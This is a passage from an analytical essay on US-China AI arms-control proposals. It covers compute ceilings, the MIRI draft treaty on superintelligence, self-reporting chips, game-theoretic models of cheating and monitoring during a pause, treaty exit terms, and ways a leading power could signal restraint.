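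By Kydd's test, a gesture builds trust only if an untrustworthy government would be less willing to make it. Suppose Beijing thinks Washington is equally likely to be cooperative or opportunistic. Both kinds of government would have agreed to the Lima sentence, so it leaves the odds even. But suppose, to use invented figures, that a cooperative government would report an embarrassing accident 80 per cent of the time and an opportunistic one 40 per cent. One report would then move the odds that Washington is cooperative from even to two to one, and three reports would move them to eight to one. If Washington instead hid an accident and Beijing discovered it, the odds would move from even to three to one against. The incident channel could therefore build trust in a way that a shared principle cannot, but it could also damage trust.

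If the channel is building trust, each government should sometimes use it to report a failure that the other did not already know about, and the next agreements should require more of both. If the sceptic is right, the two governments will use it to share only news that is already public, and will keep issuing principles that require neither to change anything. Continued meetings would fit either view. A written version of the strongest Shenzhen rule would be much better evidence against the sceptic's view, because at least one army would have to change the weapons it plans to buy.

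## Draft AI agreements and how they share costs

The measures that Washington and Beijing accepted in 2024 and 2026 left both free to build whatever AI they liked. Researchers have drafted agreements that would take capability away from both countries. A suspicious country that trails in AI would want to know where these drafts would leave it while everyone complies, and what would happen if one side stopped complying.

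### Ceilings and cuts

The table shows how several fair-sounding limits would affect a leader with 100 units of compute and a follower with 40. Its last column assumes that each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months of progress, a figure derived from the rough estimates of the American lead in the pacing debate.

| Terms | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
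| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 60 | 4.3 months |
| Each gives up 20 units | 80 | 20 | 4 | 60 | 6.5 months |
| Each gives up half | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 30 | 4.3 months |
| Leader gives up half, follower a tenth | 50 | 36 | 1.4 | 14 | 1.5 months |
| Ceiling of 100, once the follower reaches it | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Ceiling of 30 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 0 | None |

If each side gives up half, the leader can complain that it lost 50 units and the follower only 20. The follower can answer that it still has 40% as much as the leader, so it is as far behind as before. The follower is right if the assumption about doublings holds. But a general who counts how many AI agents each side can run at once may care more about the gap in units, which has fallen from 60 to 30.

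Equal cuts in units are the worst deal for the follower. A cut of 20 units takes half of the follower's 40 units but a fifth of the leader's 100. Either ceiling ends the lead, but the lower one leaves each side with 30 units, so the leader loses 70 and the follower loses 10.

### A treaty that would cede the American lead

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the same low limit on AI development for all parties. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, and want nobody to build superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades.

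The draft bans any training run of more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that for its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the limit. For runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, an American inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve in writing. Countries could keep using their existing models but could retrain them with no more than $10^{23}$ FLOP.

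The draft also restricts research, which has been cutting the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a cluster of 16 chips that is harmless today would be as useful for training as 48 of today's chips in a year and 144 in two years, and inspectors would soon have to watch ordinary computers.

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead, going without useful AI and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. The American loss might be smaller than this suggests, because the United States would keep its existing models, which are better than China's, and most of its data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. In the invented example, both sides would train under the same low ceiling, but the leader would still own 100 units of chips and the follower 40. If the agreement collapsed, the leader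 could complete any forbidden training run two and a half times as fast as the follower. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had wanted to spread atomic plants across several countries to prevent this kind of advantage.

The draft would give China a veto, which Baruch never offered Stalin. The United States and China would be the first two members of the council that runs the agreement, and the council could change policy only if both agreed. Other countries would have less say. The draft allows for more council members later, but until then India or France would live under limits set by two other governments. In return, they might get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, similar to the civil nuclear technology promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

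Each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100s into facilities it declares to the agreement's technical staff. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, so unmonitored small clusters pose little danger.

Larger hidden clusters are a more serious concern. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with around 10,000 H100s. By the draft's own figures, that many chips could finish a $10^{24}$ FLOP training run in little more than a day, and a run a hundred times larger in about four months. To find smaller data centres, the draft relies mainly on each country's own authorities, with foreign inspectors watching, and on surprise inspections and whistleblowers. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore lead much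 of the search for its own hidden chips. In the version presented at the IASEAI conference in 2026, Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding some.

### Chips that report on themselves

Inspectors would have less to look for if AI chips had built-in hardware to verify their use. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of hardware-enabled guarantees, describe a small security processor sealed in with each AI chip. It could show an inspector what the chip had computed, or block jobs that broke agreed rules. No version yet exists that rivals could trust. Scher and colleagues think a version secure enough for their purposes is probably two to five years away.

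A follower would worry about back doors, especially because people have long suspected the NSA of weakening two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the processor together and make each other justify every choice. If they can't work together, each could supply its own processor for every device, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed.

Each side would also need inspectors at the factories, and testers would examine perhaps one device in a thousand in detail. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this sampling would have a 63 per cent chance of selecting at least one.

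Aarne and Petrie also ask when cheating would pay. In their model, an equal agreement is worth 1 to each side and winning a race is worth $U$. The race ends in catastrophe with probability $p$, and the side that cheats first has a chance $q$ of winning if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither side gains by cheating if

$$U(1-p)\,q<1.$$

With $U=1.5$ and $p=0.1$, the agreement holds as long as $q$ is below 0.74. Quick detection keeps $q$ near one half, because the other side can start racing almost at once. If $p$ is above $1-1/U$, which is one third here, cheating never pays. (The paper prints this threshold as $1/U$, which doesn't follow from its own inequality.)

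Belief in the danger has little effect on compliance in this model. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent instead of 10 would still comply unless its chance of winning was above 67 per cent. This is because the model treats catastrophe as no worse than losing, although Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably rather lose to other people than to an AI.

The model also implies that the leader is the reluctant party. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning an open race, it values that race at 1.08 and turns down an equal agreement worth 1. The follower values the race at only 0.27. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could offer concessions. If the two sides' shares add up to 2, any split that gives the leader between 1.08 and 1.73 is better for both than racing. A follower that minded losing less would need more to sign. If it valued defeat at 0.3,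 it would need about 0.49, which still leaves room for a deal.

If the processors only report, both sides still own large stocks of unrestricted chips and could start a very fast race if one of them leaves the agreement. If the processors enforce the rules, a government can't simply leave and keep using its chips. But a government that secretly found a flaw could race ahead while its rival's chips stayed restricted, which raises $q$. The chips might also need regular software updates that several governments have to sign, and any of those governments could gain leverage over everyone's AI industry by withholding its signature.

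### Why a pause gets harder to police

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that the time available to catch a cheat shrinks as a pause goes on. In this model, the follower makes progress partly through its own research, at speed $a$, and partly by learning from the leader, which closes a share $\delta$ of the capability gap $G$ each month. If the leader stops, and the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, the follower draws level after

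$$T=\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. The follower has less to learn as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than its distance behind would suggest. In Gan's main case, which also lets research speed up, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. Scher and colleagues assumed that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

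Suppose both sides stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that secretly restarts after a year has four times as much compute as it had at the start and needs only 8.6 months to catch up. If it restarts after two years, it needs 5.7 months. The leader has until the follower catches up to discover the cheating and respond.

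Gan then works out how much monitoring would deter a cheat. Each side gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1 from an open race. Monitoring turns up a secret programme at an average rate of $m$ per month, so the chance of catching it within $w$ months is $1-e^{-mw}$. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$m\ge\frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{3.2-1}{2.5-1}\approx\frac{0.383}{w}.$$

Monitoring at level $m$ lowers each side's payoff by $27m$. Restraint is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither side will accept an $m$ above about 0.056. At that level, the leader needs at least 6.9 months to respond. From month 18.9 on, it has less time than that, and enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each side's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

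| Change to the main case | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader's share of power is 55%, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | It cannot start |

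The last row shows a problem with using generous terms to win over the follower. A larger cut by the leader would make the limit fairer to the follower but leave less time to catch it cheating. A follower with equal compute would draw level with the leader in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would let such an agreement start, so negotiators may need cheaper inspection before they can offer fairer terms.

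Gan invented the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so the model's figures in months are not forecasts. The model also counts any follower that passes the paused leader as a decisive winner, although in the main case a leader that restarted on schedule would still reach the most advanced AI first. The monitoring costs leave out the harm of inspectors learning military or commercial secrets. Deterrence in the model is weak protection. At the start, monitoring needs to catch only 32 per cent of secret programmes to make cheating unprofitable, but a government that thought a single successful programme would be fatal would want it to catch far more.

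The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. It is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan describes as a pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. A treaty that also froze each side's stock of chips would prevent the shift over time that Gan describes, but it would hold the follower at 40 units against the leader's 100.

### How a limit ends

A follower that accepts a limit for two years gives up much less than one that accepts it for decades. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly describe how an unhappy member can leave.

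Finke assumes a ceiling on training compute that rises as the danger falls, and compares conditions for raising it. Finke gives the most weight to whether a condition tracks the real danger, and then considers whether it leaves governments enough freedom, whether everyone can tell when it has been met, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties. An expiry date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the year before it preparing to race. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments could disagree with its verdict and might refuse to sign if they had to obey it.

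Finke recommends a fixed period, followed by conditions that a new organisation would set, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This is sensible given how little anyone knows about what safe development would require. But the follower would sign before knowing the terms of its release, and might have lost ground outside the agreement by the time it learned them. A follower could reasonably ask for the ceiling to rise automatically unless both sides voted to keep it.

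Scher and colleagues want their limits to last until conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest judging this by whether a research field has years of success at controlling AI, a consensus that its methods work, and strong protection against misuse. Because both council members would have to agree to relax the limits, either could keep them in place forever.

The drafts differ sharply over what happens to a member that leaves. Finke proposes four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. This would let members respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice and proof that the departing country can no longer build dangerous AI. Members would deny outsiders access to powerful chips and could move from sanctions to disrupting outsiders' AI projects.

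A country that left Scher's agreement would therefore still be bound by the limit. This would reassure a follower that fears the leader will leave. It would be much worse for a follower that suspects the leader of hiding chips, because the follower couldn't legally resume its own programme in response. Some governments might never have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without its easier exit.

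### What a leader could promise

If an agreement failed, or nobody signed one, one country might end up far ahead in AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. Their approach would let the United States keep building powerful AI, and is meant to make a frightened rival less likely to attack first.

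They sort costly signals by when the leader pays and whether its later conduct changes the price:

| Type of cost | When the leader pays | AI example | Why a rival might doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, written into the rules its AI models follow | Voters may not punish a broken promise to an enemy |
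| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Research to make models obey those rules | A leader that plans to dominate would pay too |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research | The same leader would keep paying until it was ready |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its promise | AI chips kept in another country, which could destroy them if the leader attacked | The leader might seize them or no longer need them |

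The chips abroad are the most interesting of these, because the United States could keep using them remotely and would lose them only if it broke its word. But no one knows how many would be enough. In the model by Patell and Guest, tied hands stop an aggressive leader only if the penalty is at least as large as what it would gain from domination. A country with overwhelming power might gain so much that even a penalty that looks enormous today would seem trivial. Its intentions could also change. A president who sincerely promised restraint might come to like the idea of domination once it was possible, or might be succeeded by someone who never agreed with restraint.

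The argument against using sunk costs as signals is strong when every kind of leader loses the same amount by sending the signal. But the six-month halt suggested for the hypothetical freeze also makes domination less likely, so leaders who value domination more lose more. If the halt lowers the leader's chance of a decisive advantage by 20 percentage points, a leader that values domination at 50 loses 10, while one that values it at 5 loses 1. A rival could therefore learn more about the leader's aims from the halt than from another billion dollars of safety research.

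Patell and Guest also discuss ways to make an attack difficult or impossible. "Active shields" are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, or that stop working inside another country's borders. Under "automatic degradation", the leader's military data centres might lose power if a monitoring system detected that the leader had struck first. The AI models might also refuse to help with an attack. Each idea works only if the leader doesn't secretly build unrestricted weapons or models and nobody fools the sensors. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the shields, degradation or escrow today.

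Their more ordinary suggestions include regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and the decision to go to war. That oversight would depend partly on how the law defines a conflict. A 2014 war powers bill defined a significant conflict as one that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, but a first strike with AI could be over much sooner.

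None of these measures would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Patell and Guest think the measures could still help with an unsure rival, which might need only a little reassurance to decide against a war.

### Objections from Beijing and Washington

China's main complaint since 2022 has been about chips. Scher and colleagues direct their export controls mainly at countries outside the agreement, which suggests that China would escape them by joining, but Beijing would want a firm promise. In Gan's model, by contrast, controls on the follower's hardware and better protection of the leader's research are useful ways to gain time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, and halving what it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. To help solve the monitoring problem,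 China would be asked to accept the restrictions it most wants removed.

Taiwan would be another difficulty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement without joining, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They cite an existing nuclear inspection arrangement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA. China claims Taiwan and might well object to a new arrangement that gave the United States a similar role in overseeing Taiwan's most valuable industry.

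Beijing could also point out that Patell and Guest offer China survival, but only in second place. A Chinese leader who believed every American promise not to attack might still refuse a limit that kept China in second place permanently.

The United States would have to let Chinese inspectors examine the code and data for its medium-sized training runs and stop any run they disliked. American inspectors would have the same power in China, but that would not satisfy a government that rejects any outside control of its AI, or officials who think China is better at hiding things. The American government could also owe companies large sums if it took over their chips, and Scher and colleagues don't estimate how much.

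The case for the draft treaty is weakest with a government that doubts the danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development, but they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade leaders to act. A leader who accepted that figure might agree, but one who put the chance at 0.01 per cent would think the treaty meant giving up decades of progress for very little in return.
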